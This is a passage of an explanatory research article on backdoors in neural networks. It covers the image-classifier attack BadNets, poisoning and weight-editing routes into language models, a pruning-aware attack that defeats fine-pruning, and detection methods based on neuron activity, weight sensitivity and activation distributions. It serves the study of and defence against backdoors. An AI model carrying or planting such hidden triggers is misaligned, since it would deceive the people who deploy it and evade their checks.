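# Location and capacity of backdoors in overparameterised neural networks

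## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean for a network to have spare capacity?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a neural network. The network behaves normally until an input carries a particular pattern, the trigger, and then it gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. ("Trojan" is another word for the same thing.)

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training on examples. A backdoor usually consists of the values of some of the same weights that do the network's ordinary work, rather than a separate file or line of code, so anyone who wants to find or remove it has to ask which weights those are. They may also ask how the network had room for the backdoor. Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have many more parameters than they need to fit their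 training task, and one popular explanation is that the backdoor occupies the surplus. Testing this explanation takes care because researchers use "capacity" and "where" in several ways.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier sorts photographs of traffic signs by type and is trained on 10,000 of them. An attacker picks 100 photographs of stop signs, adds a small yellow square to each and changes their labels to "speed limit". The yellow square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target, and the poison fraction, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 1%. After training, a buyer tests the network on 1,000 ordinary photographs. It classifies 950 correctly, a clean accuracy of 95%, whereas a network trained on unaltered data might have reached 95.5%. The attacker then tests 200 new photographs of stop signs with the yellow square,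 and the network labels 196 of them "speed limit", an attack success rate of 98%. The buyer sees nothing wrong because none of the buyer's test photographs contain the square.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if the input carries the trigger. This excludes a network that confuses stop signs with speed limits even without a trigger. It also excludes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an untampered network get them wrong. Each alteration typically works on only one image.

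In practice, backdoors can be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors and adversarial examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, to test detection methods. False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme because detectors kept flagging ordinary classification errors. Some adversarial alterations also work on many images, which makes them look very much like triggers.

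Backdoors also differ in the complexity of the rule the network must learn. In the example above, the network might learn that a sticker on any sign means "speed limit". If the attacker wants only stop signs to change, the network has to learn the conjunction of sticker and stop sign. The TrojAI team enforced this by also putting triggers on other signs and keeping those signs' correct labels.

### The first demonstration

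The sticker example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which gave the first demonstration of a backdoor attack on an image classifier. Gu and colleagues trained a detector of US traffic signs with three triggers in turn, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The network classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% without a backdoor, and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% with the three backdoors. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

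In the network backdoored with the bomb trigger, accuracy on the ordinary task fell from 88.3% to 76.3% for speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues trained only one network per trigger for this attack, so it is hard to tell whether the backdoor or chance variation between training runs caused the drop.

A backdoor has to detect its trigger and override the network's normal answer when the trigger is present. The obvious design uses a second network as the detector and a merging layer for the override. But the buyer specifies the architecture, so the attacker has to fit the detector inside the existing network. This raises the question of whether that network has enough spare capacity.

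Gu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits to raise every digit's label by one whenever the trigger appeared, so that a 3 became a 4. This would seem to require two digit classifiers and a trigger detector. The network learned the task without any change to its architecture, with an average error of 0.48% on clean digits, against 0.50% for the baseline, and 0.56% on digits with the trigger. These error rates fit two explanations. The network may have had room for two more networks, or it may have needed very little extra room because it could recognise the digit once, with the features it already had, and shift only the answer at the end.

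### How a backdoor gets in

Poisoned training data is the route in the example and, according to Reese and colleagues, the most common one in the research literature. An attacker can also start from a finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, some of them poisoned. And someone with access to the weights can edit them directly; Gu and colleagues already listed setting the parameters by hand among the attacker's options. (Reese and colleagues add backdoors in the architecture itself, such as a malicious activation function. Those do have a component of their own, so they raise a different problem.)

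How a backdoor is added affects what an investigator later finds. When the TrojAI team trained classifiers from scratch, each from a different random seed, the weights varied greatly between models. When the team instead added backdoors to pre-trained models, the weights changed very little, which in some ways made weight analysis (judging a model from statistics of its parameters) easier.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes BadEdit, which edits a language model's weights directly. It treats the backdoor as a small correction to the model's stored knowledge and needs only about 15 samples. According to the survey, later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors from poisoned data, while edited weights last longer. Survival also depends on which layers the fine-tuning changes. When Gu and colleagues retrained their US sign network for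 Swedish signs, the backdoor survived in weakened form, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The retraining replaced only the last, fully connected layers, and the neurons that responded to the trigger were in earlier layers.

### The parts one can search

A neuron is the smallest unit of a network. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is its activation. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images when backdoor research began, a layer applies small filters across the whole image. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, which effectively maps where one feature occurs in the image.

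Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. MLP blocks, which are small networks of ordinary neurons, transform the information at each position separately. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Anyone looking for a backdoor in that model has 1,024 heads to check, as well as the MLP neurons.

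*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that earlier work has linked backdoors to embeddings (the numbers that first represent each token), intermediate neurons, attention blocks, MLP blocks and the residual stream. There is therefore no default place in a network to look for a backdoor.

### Pruning and what it says about surplus

The clearest evidence that networks contain more than they need comes from pruning, the removal of weights or larger parts from a trained network. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, without loss of accuracy. They trained each network to learn which connections mattered, deleted the others and then retrained what remained. Because of the retraining, the AlexNet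 result shows that 11% of the weights can match the full network's accuracy, but not that the other 89% were doing nothing before the cut.

Language models show less spare capacity, at least when pruned with quick methods. *OPTIMA* (2025) reports that removing half of one model's weights with a simple one-pass method lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.57% to 47.79%. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) puts the limit for one-pass methods at roughly 70% of weights removed, and cites a slower, iterative method from 2026 that kept models functional at 90%. So how redundant a network appears depends on the pruning method and on the test used afterwards.

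How much spare capacity a network has also depends on the size of the pieces removed. *ROSE* (2026) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which removes single weights, from structured pruning, which removes whole channels, heads, filters or layers. A network could work without most of its individual weights and still need every channel. This matters for backdoors because a backdoor's rule might consist of a few weights in each of many channels.

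### Three meanings of capacity

The simplest definition of capacity is parameter count. VGG-16 has more capacity than AlexNet in this sense because it has 138 million parameters and AlexNet has 61 million. Parameter count depends only on the architecture, so it doesn't show how much of that capacity the task uses.

Capacity can also mean what a class of models can memorise. Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2020), in *Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks*, describe a network's representation power as its ability to assign the right label to every training point. In this sense, a backdoor adds to what the network must memorise, such as 100 altered photographs on top of 9,900 ordinary ones, and the network has enough capacity if some setting of its weights fits both.

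Utilisation, by contrast, concerns one trained network and the data that pass through it. Bajcsy and colleagues treat each neuron in a layer as on (positive output) or off, so a layer of *n* neurons has 2^*n* possible states, and record which states the training data produce. If several labels share a state, the layer may be too small or poorly trained. They count states that never occur as redundancy.

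Reese and colleagues apply the idea to ResNet101, a large image classifier. One of its layers has 64 channels and therefore 2^64 possible states at each position in the image, about 18 billion billion. Across 2,500 images of a single type of traffic sign, the layer produced 5,366,576 different states, which is practically zero as a share of what is possible. The share is tiny mostly because the number of possible states is so large, so it does not show that the layer has an immense reserve. The layer's output has 56 by 56 positions per image, so 2,500 images can show at most 7.84 million states, and more than two thirds of that maximum occurred. A less extreme version of the measure divides the entropy of the observed states, their information content in bits, by the maximum of 64. With this many observations, the result cannot exceed about 36%.

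A network can easily have spare capacity in one of these three senses but not another, and explanations of backdoors do not always specify which sense is meant. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) found unusual links between shallow and deep layers in a backdoored classifier and suggested, as a possible explanation, that the network had used "extra capacity" to learn the trigger. This could mean surplus weights, room to memorise or idle neurons, and the links would look the same in each case.

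A layer can have spare capacity even if none of its neurons is idle. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, each either on or off, and so 1,024 possible states. Ordinary traffic signs produce 200 of these states, and every neuron is on for some signs and off for others. A backdoor could use one of the remaining 824 states. A defence that prunes neurons that stay inactive on normal inputs would not remove it, because every neuron is active for some signs.

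### Three meanings of where

A backdoor's location can mean where the network recognises the trigger. In the digit network of Gu and colleagues, some first-layer filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. Their traffic-sign network had no such filters, possibly because the stickers used as triggers appeared at many sizes and angles and the network used several layers to detect them. But its last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons that became active only when a sticker was present.

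A backdoor's location can also mean where the network changes its output, which may be far from where it processes the trigger. The model that Kulumba and colleagues studied switches from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. Attention heads in early layers gather the phrase into the last token position, but the MLP block in the final layer makes the largest single contribution to producing French words.

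A backdoor's location can also mean the parts of the network that cause its effect, meaning those sufficient or necessary for it. Activations alone cannot identify these parts, since a neuron may respond to the trigger without influencing the answer. Gu and colleagues intervened by multiplying the weights into their three groups of neurons by 100. Accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger dropped from 61.6% to 30.8%, so the neurons did drive the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs also dropped, from 74.9% to 59.4%, which suggests that the neurons were somewhat active on ordinary inputs.

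The standard tool in language models is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another. It also works for the traffic signs. Suppose the score for "speed limit" minus the score for "stop" is +6 with the sticker and −4 without it. If copying one channel's activation from the sticker run into the run without a sticker raises this difference to +1, the channel has recovered (1 + 4) / (6 + 4), or 50%, of the effect. A recovery near 100% would make the channel sufficient on its own. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the channel is necessary.

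The two tests can give different results. If two channels each detect the sticker and either can change the answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so the backdoor still works when only one is removed. The tests can also agree. *SafeSeek* (2026) isolated parts of two language models that made up less than 4% of each model but still carried a backdoor with over 90% attack success. Removing those parts largely eliminated the backdoor.

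A component can be necessary for a backdoor without being specific to it. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the language switch at any layer by corrupting the last token position, but this also damaged the model's other abilities, because the model predicts its next word from that position. A more useful definition of a backdoor neuron is therefore a neuron or channel whose removal lowers the attack success rate much more than clean accuracy. Some backdoors may have few components that meet this standard. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares the attention heads that carry a language-switching trigger with those that carry language identity in ordinary text. Where the two sets overlap, removing the trigger's heads also removes heads that the model uses for normal French.

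## Do backdoors occupy neurons that normal inputs leave idle?

The idea that a backdoor sits in idle neurons goes back to the US traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues, in which three groups of neurons became active only when a sticker was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), two of whom had worked on that network, generalised this observation in *Fine-Pruning* and based a defence on it. They argued that a network which misbehaves on triggered inputs but still behaves on clean ones must have had spare learning capacity, and that the backdoor takes over neurons that are dormant (output zero) on clean inputs. If this is right, removing those neurons should remove the backdoor, even if the defender knows nothing about the trigger.

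### The pruning test

The defender needs only the network and a set of clean inputs. The defender runs the inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures clean accuracy after each removal. Pruning stops when clean accuracy falls below a preset limit. Liu and colleagues knew the triggers, so they could also track the attack success rate. They pruned only the last convolutional layer, where they expected pruning to have the largest effect, and treated each channel as one neuron.

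Liu and colleagues tried this on three networks. The first was a face recogniser for 1,283 people that identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one target person. To train it, they added the sunglasses to the faces of 180 people. The second recognised spoken digits and raised the digit by one when the recording contained a particular noise pattern. They trained it on 3,000 normal recordings and 300 altered ones. The third was a traffic-sign detector that gave a random wrong answer for any sign with a Post-it note on it. Its training data included a triggered copy of every image. Poisoned examples made up a large share of the training data, from about 9% for speech to half for the traffic signs.

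Pruning went through roughly three phases. It began with neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, and nothing changed. Then came neurons that only triggered inputs activated, and the attack success rate collapsed while clean accuracy held. After that, pruning cut into neurons that the normal task used. With a stopping point of about 4% lost clean accuracy, attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. (Any wrong answer counted as a success in the traffic-sign attack, which partly explains why its figure stayed high.)

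Liu and colleagues had to remove between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons before the backdoor failed, so much of the layer apparently contributed to neither the clean task nor the backdoor. This late failure doesn't quite fit the idle-neuron claim, because the ranking uses clean inputs only. Neurons that are silent on those inputs should be removed early, along with neurons that never activate at all. Either the longest-lasting backdoor neurons were weakly active on clean inputs, or several silent neurons served the same function and the backdoor survived until the last of them was removed.

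### A strong claim and a weak claim

The claim that a backdoor sits in neurons that normal inputs leave idle is easily confused with a weaker claim. The weaker claim is that the backdoor uses degrees of freedom that the main task does not need, wherever in the network they are.

Pruning neurons that were quiet on normal inputs disabled or weakened the backdoor with little effect on the normal task. This supports the strong claim, that the backdoor occupies those neurons, for these three networks. The attack's success supports only the weak claim, that the network had spare capacity. The weak claim is almost trivially true, because a network that learns the backdoor without losing accuracy on its normal task must have enough capacity for both.

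The weak claim adds to this only if it comes with a separate measure of spare capacity or a prediction that could turn out false. One such prediction is that a network barely large enough for its main task should lose clean accuracy when an attacker adds a backdoor. Another is that the main task and the backdoor task should interfere very little with each other in the weights. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) measures this interference. It estimates the change in weights that corresponds to the triggered task, treats the remaining change as the clean task, and calculates an error for how poorly the two separate.

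### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues then tested whether they could defeat their own defence by making the same small set of neurons handle both clean and triggered inputs. They trained a network on clean data, removed its dormant neurons and trained the rest on poisoned data. Then they put the removed neurons back, adjusted so that they stayed dormant on clean inputs. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first removes these restored neurons and leaves the backdoor intact.

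Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack made clean and triggered inputs share neurons in all three networks. In the face recogniser, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both kinds of input, and both activated the remaining neurons. The speech network used 15% of the layer's neurons for both, and the traffic-sign network used 3%. When the face recogniser was pruned, its clean accuracy fell below 23% before the attack success rate dropped. In the speech network, pruning until the attack success rate fell to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% under the baseline attack.

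The strong claim is therefore false as a general rule. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which clean and backdoor behaviour could share neurons. The backdoor might suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or it might depend on how strongly a neuron activates. This strength can vary because the usual activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for negative sums but can output any positive number.

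The results are consistent with the weak claim, but they hint that a network can run out of spare capacity. The traffic-sign network that used 3% of the layer had a clean accuracy of 82.0% and an attack success rate of 89.9%, compared with 84.9% and 99.1% for the version with an ordinary backdoor. In the face and speech networks, where more of the layer remained in use, the differences were one percentage point or less. However, the comparison includes only one network of each kind, so chance variation between training runs could also explain these results.

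The other defence was fine-tuning on clean data. Liu and colleagues argued that it should fail against an ordinary backdoor because training changes a neuron's weights only if some input activates the neuron, and clean inputs do not activate the backdoor neurons. If the backdoor shares neurons with the normal task, clean inputs do activate them, and fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor. They therefore combined the two defences, using pruning to remove a backdoor in idle neurons and fine-tuning to overwrite one in shared neurons. The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows.

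| Network | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | shared neurons | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | shared neurons | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | shared neurons | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The combination did at least as well as fine-tuning alone in every row, but the explanation fits only the traffic-sign results. There, fine-tuning alone barely affected the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the success of the one in shared neurons. For speech, it worked slightly better on the ordinary backdoor. For faces, it removed the ordinary backdoor completely, even though Liu and colleagues used this network to illustrate dormant backdoor neurons. If clean inputs had left those neurons at zero, training on clean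 inputs could not have changed their weights. Presumably some clean inputs did activate them, which can happen even when a neuron's average activation is low, or the fine-tuning changed other layers enough to stop the trigger from working.

### Sharing without an adaptive attacker

The shared neurons in that experiment came from a deliberate effort to defeat pruning. Veldanda and Garg (2020) found in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* that sharing can also happen without such an effort. They trained the same sunglasses backdoor with different settings, such as the learning rate, batch size and initial weights. In some of the resulting networks, clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons and fine-pruning failed. In their comparison of defences, fine-pruning lowered the success rate of a sunglasses backdoor only from 99.98% to 95.97%.

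Veldanda and Garg tested fine-pruning on nine attacks and counted it as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 20%. It succeeded against only one, which used fixed noise as the trigger on a digit classifier. Fine-pruning barely reduced the success rate of a sticky-note trigger on traffic signs, from 99.82% to 99.69%, although Liu and colleagues had reported a large reduction for a similar trigger.

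Two of the nine attacks each put three triggers (lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses) into a face recogniser. In one network, each trigger had a different target. After fine-pruning, the lipstick trigger still worked 52% of the time and the eyebrow trigger 82%, but the sunglasses trigger no longer worked. In the other network, all three triggers had the same target, and the sunglasses trigger still worked 95% of the time after fine-pruning. So backdoors in the same network can differ in how well they survive pruning, and the trigger alone does not determine where training puts the backdoor.

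Veldanda and Garg searched through training settings to find cases where the defence fails, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces shared neurons. But the results do undermine the strong claim as a description of what training naturally does. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) reports an even clearer failure of pruning against an attack that can generate a trigger for any target class. At every level of pruning, the attack success rate fell considerably less than clean accuracy, so the least active neurons in that network mattered more to the normal task than to the backdoor.

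Low activity on clean inputs is therefore an unreliable sign of a backdoor neuron. Later work has tried other criteria, including how much the trigger changes a neuron's activation. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses this change as the standard for judging earlier defences.

### Measuring how much capacity a class uses

A test of the weak claim requires some measure of how much capacity a task takes up. The most direct attempt comes from a team at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues (2022), in *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns*, apply the on-off states from the previous section to one class at a time. They run all the images of the class through the network and calculate each unit's utilisation in two main ways, where *n* is the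 unit's number of possible states:

state-count utilisation = (number of different states observed) / *n*

entropy utilisation = *H* / log₂ *n*, where *H* = −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ

Here *q*ᵢ is the share of observations in which the unit was in state *i*. The state count does not measure how often each state occurs, while entropy is highest when all the states occur equally often.

A unit with 4 outputs has 16 possible states. If 16 observations produce six different states, which occur 8, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times, state-count utilisation is 6/16, or 37.5%. The entropy is (1/2 × 1) + 3 × (1/8 × 3) + 2 × (1/16 × 4) = 2.125 bits out of a possible 4, so entropy utilisation is 53%. If the six states occurred equally often, entropy utilisation would be 65%.

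In their 2020 work on small networks, Bajcsy and colleagues measured the shortfall instead and called it inefficiency. This measure allots an equal share of the possible states to each class. If the unit in the example serves two classes, each has 8 states to itself, and a class that used its 8 states evenly would have an entropy of 3 bits. The class in the example has 2.125, so its inefficiency is 0.875 bits. (In formal terms, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*p*), where *p* is 1/8, the probability of each allotted state under even use.)

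The NIST team expected a backdoor to lower inefficiency because the network would have more to encode. They tested this on tiny networks with six hidden layers of eight neurons each, trained to separate blue dots from orange dots on a plane. The backdoor was a patch inside the blue region where the dots had orange labels. Compared with a network without a backdoor, inefficiency fell as expected for the blue class, by more than 0.454, but rose by more than 0.702 for the orange class. A patch 2.25 times as large produced changes 2.24 and 2.37 times as large in the two classes.

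That near-proportionality suggests that the measure detected a real effect. However, retraining a network from a different starting point also changed its inefficiency, with an average standard deviation of up to about 0.46, roughly the size of the smallest change for the blue class. When the dots formed two intertwined spirals, which are harder to separate, the backdoor's effect was much smaller, and the team could not clearly distinguish it from this variation.

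The same experiments showed that information about the classes was spread over several layers, and that the last layers carried less information about the backdoor than earlier ones. This is another reason for caution about the original pruning test by Liu and colleagues, which covered one late layer and might have missed important parts of a backdoor in other layers.

### Only 35 states in common

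The NIST team then compared four full-sized traffic-sign classifiers, all ResNet101 networks, using only clean images. Three of the networks had backdoors and one did not. Utilisation had approximately the same distribution in all four. A few ranges of values, such as 29.5% to 31.5% entropy utilisation, occurred only in the backdoored networks, at particular units near the input. But the four networks had learned different sets of signs, and only one was clean, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a backdoor from ordinary variation.

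The most striking result came from a backdoor triggered by Kelvin, an Instagram filter that shifts the colours of the whole image towards green, brown and orange. The team listed the states of the 64-channel layer described in the previous section that occurred more than 100 times in 2,500 clean images of one pedestrian-crossing sign, then did the same for 2,500 images of that sign with the filter. Only 35 states were on both lists. For comparison, two ordinary sign classes had 1,476 and 3,633 such frequent states at this layer. The team concluded that a backdoored network has completely independent states for clean and triggered signs.

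Little overlap would not necessarily mean that the backdoor has part of the network's capacity to itself. The filter changes every pixel, and the layer is close to the input, where activations depend heavily on colour, so a network without a backdoor might show just as little overlap. Running the filtered images through a clean network would easily check this, but the comparisons that Bajcsy and colleagues set out in 2022 paired the clean network only with clean images.

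Ordinary signs have little in common at this layer either. When Bajcsy and colleagues compared clean images of "parent and child" and "give way" signs, the frequent states that both classes shared came mainly from blue sky and overexposed areas, and almost none came from the signs themselves. Even the red rims produced different states because they were different shades of red.

Counting whole states also doesn't show whether clean and filtered images activate different channels. Two states differ if even one of the 64 channels is on in one and off in the other, so the two sets of images could activate exactly the same channels, in different combinations, without sharing a single state. The figure of 35 is therefore not evidence for the strong claim, which is about neurons that clean inputs never activate. It would be some evidence for the weak claim if a clean network had much more overlap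 on the same images.

The team had assumed that a hidden class would increase the utilisation of some units, but at the first few units of the network, utilisation was about 10 percentage points lower for the filtered images than for clean ones. They attribute this to the filter reducing the variety of colours, which leaves fewer distinct states. At these units, then, the measure seems to reflect the filter's effect on the images rather than how much capacity the backdoor needed. A fairer test would use a small sticker as the trigger, measure utilisation at a later layer, and include a clean network as the control.

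### Spare neurons and spare directions

Some researchers have recently built backdoors directly into a network's weights. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, fitted a working backdoor into fewer than ten dormant neurons of a language model. Idle neurons can be enough for a backdoor, at least when someone chooses them deliberately. Training may well put a backdoor elsewhere, and in language models some triggers use attention heads that are also necessary for processing ordinary text.

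The backdoor in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) relies on neurons that clean inputs activate, and its design can leave out any that are permanently inactive. It uses a spare direction, a combination of activations across many neurons that clean inputs hardly ever produce. As in the ten-neuron example of the previous section, a network can have room for a backdoor even if clean inputs use every neuron, so the weak claim can hold without the strong one.

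For backdoors that a network learns from poisoned data, the evidence on directions is less direct. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) found that activations for triggered images from other classes resembled those for clean images of the target class less closely than the clean images' activations resembled one another. For all but two attacks, the triggered images' resemblance to the target class was also weaker in the 13th and 17th layers than in earlier layers. So the network can give a triggered image the target label without representing it as a typical member of that class. Some of the difference must come from the image's original content, since a stop sign with a sticker still has most of the features of a stop sign. Showing that the backdoor uses a spare direction would also require accounting for those features and showing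 that the normal task makes little use of the direction that remains.

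## Which neurons and layers carry a backdoor in an image classifier?

Anyone who knows the trigger can look for backdoor neurons directly, by running the same images through the network with and without it and recording which neurons respond differently. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call the average difference the trigger-activated change. For channel *k* it is

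TACₖ = average over images *x* of ‖*F*ₖ(*x*) − *F*ₖ(*x*′)‖

where *F*ₖ(*x*) is the channel's output for an image and *x*′ is the same image with the trigger. A defender usually doesn't have the trigger and needs a substitute for this measurement. Low activity on clean images, the criterion behind fine-pruning, turned out to be a poor one. Later criteria rely instead on the weights, on a few clean images or on the poisoned training set.

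### Neurons that react to small changes in their weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for neurons whose weights need only a small change to cause errors on clean images. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights *w* by 1 + δ and its constant *b* by 1 + ξ. They then search for the values of δ and ξ, across all neurons at once, that raise the loss *L* (the training measure of error) the most:

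max *L*((1 + δ)*w*, (1 + ξ)*b*), with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε

They tried this on three copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, trained on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10. For the same ε, the two copies with backdoors made more errors than the clean one, and they mostly misclassified images as the attacker's target class, even though no image had a trigger.

A small change to a neuron's weights and constant can activate it without the trigger if it is already close to activating. Suppose its weighted inputs add up to −1 on a clean image and its constant is 0.9. The sum is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, shrinking the weights by 40% and enlarging the constant by 40% gives −0.6 + 1.26 = 0.66, so the neuron becomes active. Wu and Wang's explanation assumes that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs, which is often false. But the measurement doesn't depend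 on that assumption, because the same change can strengthen a neuron that is already active.

To choose which neurons to remove, they give each one a mask *m* between 0 and 1 and minimise

α *L*(*mw*, *b*) + (1 − α) max *L*((*m* + δ)*w*, (1 + ξ)*b*)

The first term keeps the network accurate on clean images, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst small change. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and removed neurons whose mask values ended below 0.2. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to fit the masks. Before pruning, six attacks had success rates between 93% and 100%. Pruning reduced five of these rates to below 1% and the sixth to 3.98%, and it lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.47 percentage points.

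However, sensitive neurons are not always backdoor neurons. Wu and Wang also searched for damaging changes with ten optimisation steps instead of one. With ε = 0.4, the extra steps increased the number of neurons removed from 233 to 296, but the attack success rate of a blended trigger (a faint pattern over the whole image) rose from 0.46% to 31.34%. With ε = 0.1, ten steps removed only 259 neurons and left the attack success rate at 0.90%. Apparently, a large perturbation makes so many neurons sensitive that the backdoor neurons no longer stand out.

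Clean networks have sensitive neurons too. Reese and colleagues report that networks often learn exploitable shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, without any attacker. A neuron that carries such a shortcut could easily look like a backdoor neuron.

### Channels with unusually large weights

The method of Zheng and colleagues needs no images at all. A small trigger changes the network's answer, so they expected some channels to react strongly to small changes in the image. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. It is hard to calculate exactly for a channel deep inside a network, but it has a simple upper bound:

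bound for channel *k* in layer *l* = σ(*W*ₖ) × σ(*W*₁) × … × σ(*W*ₗ₋₁)

Here σ(*W*₁) is the largest factor by which the first layer's weights can stretch any input, and σ(*W*ₖ) is the same quantity for the channel's own weights. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so comparing them requires only σ(*W*ₖ). The defender removes every channel whose σ(*W*ₖ) is more than *u* standard deviations above the layer's mean. Zheng and colleagues used *u* = 3 for CIFAR-10.

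Suppose a toy layer has eight channels with the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 3.0. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.67. With *u* = 2, the threshold is 2.59 and the rule removes only the eighth channel. With *u* = 3, the threshold is 3.26 and the rule removes nothing. Even if the eighth channel's value were 100, the rule would not remove it with *u* = 3, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. In a layer of *K* channels, no value can be more than √(*K* − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.65 for eight channels. Real layers are wide enough to avoid this problem. Those of ResNet-18, for example, have at least 64 channels.

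A related problem does affect wide layers. Suppose two channels in the toy layer carry the backdoor, so the seventh channel also has a value of 3.0. The mean rises to 1.5 and the standard deviation to 0.87, so the threshold for *u* = 2 is 3.25 and the rule removes neither channel. With *u* = 3, the rule always removes fewer than a tenth of the channels in a layer, whatever its width. It therefore works only if the backdoor is concentrated in a small part of each layer.

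The bound also depends on how the network represents a function. Dividing the eighth channel's weights and constant by three, and multiplying every weight applied to its output by three, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged but lower the channel's value to 1.0, which is ordinary for this layer. So large weights can reveal a backdoor only if training tends to produce them.

Zheng and colleagues found a strong correlation between each channel's bound and its trigger-activated change in a ResNet-18 with a small patch as the trigger. In some layers, a few channels reacted extremely strongly to the trigger, and most of these had abnormally high bounds. Across seven attacks, removing channels with abnormally high bounds lowered the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy from 94.03% to 93.36%.

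The separation was weakest for a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters images from the target class without changing their labels. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this attack produces less extreme bounds.

### Neurons with two populations of inputs

The same researchers also looked for traces that poisoned training data leave in a neuron's values. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, start with a formal definition. They measure the network's loss on triggered images against the true labels, which is high while the backdoor works. A neuron counts as a backdoor neuron if removing it lowers this loss by more than a threshold τ:

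*L*(*F*) − *L*(*F* without neuron *k*) > τ

This definition does not account for clean accuracy. It also applies to one neuron at a time, so it would miss neurons that can replace one another.

Their criterion uses the pre-activation, which is a channel's largest value in an image before the non-linear function. In most neurons, clean and triggered images produced nearly the same bell-shaped distribution. In backdoor neurons, the triggered images formed a second bell with a different mean. If a fraction ρ of the training images has the trigger, the neuron's values over the whole training set follow

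(1 − ρ) *N*(μ, σ²) + ρ *N*(μ′, σ′²)

where *N*(μ, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

A defender who has the training set, but doesn't know which images the attacker altered, can detect this mixture from its entropy. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so the defender rescales every neuron's values to a variance of 1 and removes neurons with unusually low entropy for their layer. If the poison fraction is 10%, both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 6 apart, the entropy after rescaling is about 1.0, compared with 1.42 for a single bell curve (using natural logarithms). If the means are only 1 apart, the entropy is still almost exactly 1.42, so the test doesn't detect the mixture.

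A defender who has only the finished network and some clean images can use batch normalisation. This component, common in convolutional networks, records the mean and variance of each channel's values during training. If some of the training images had the trigger, the recorded values for a backdoor neuron describe the mixture and will not match those from clean images. Zheng and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

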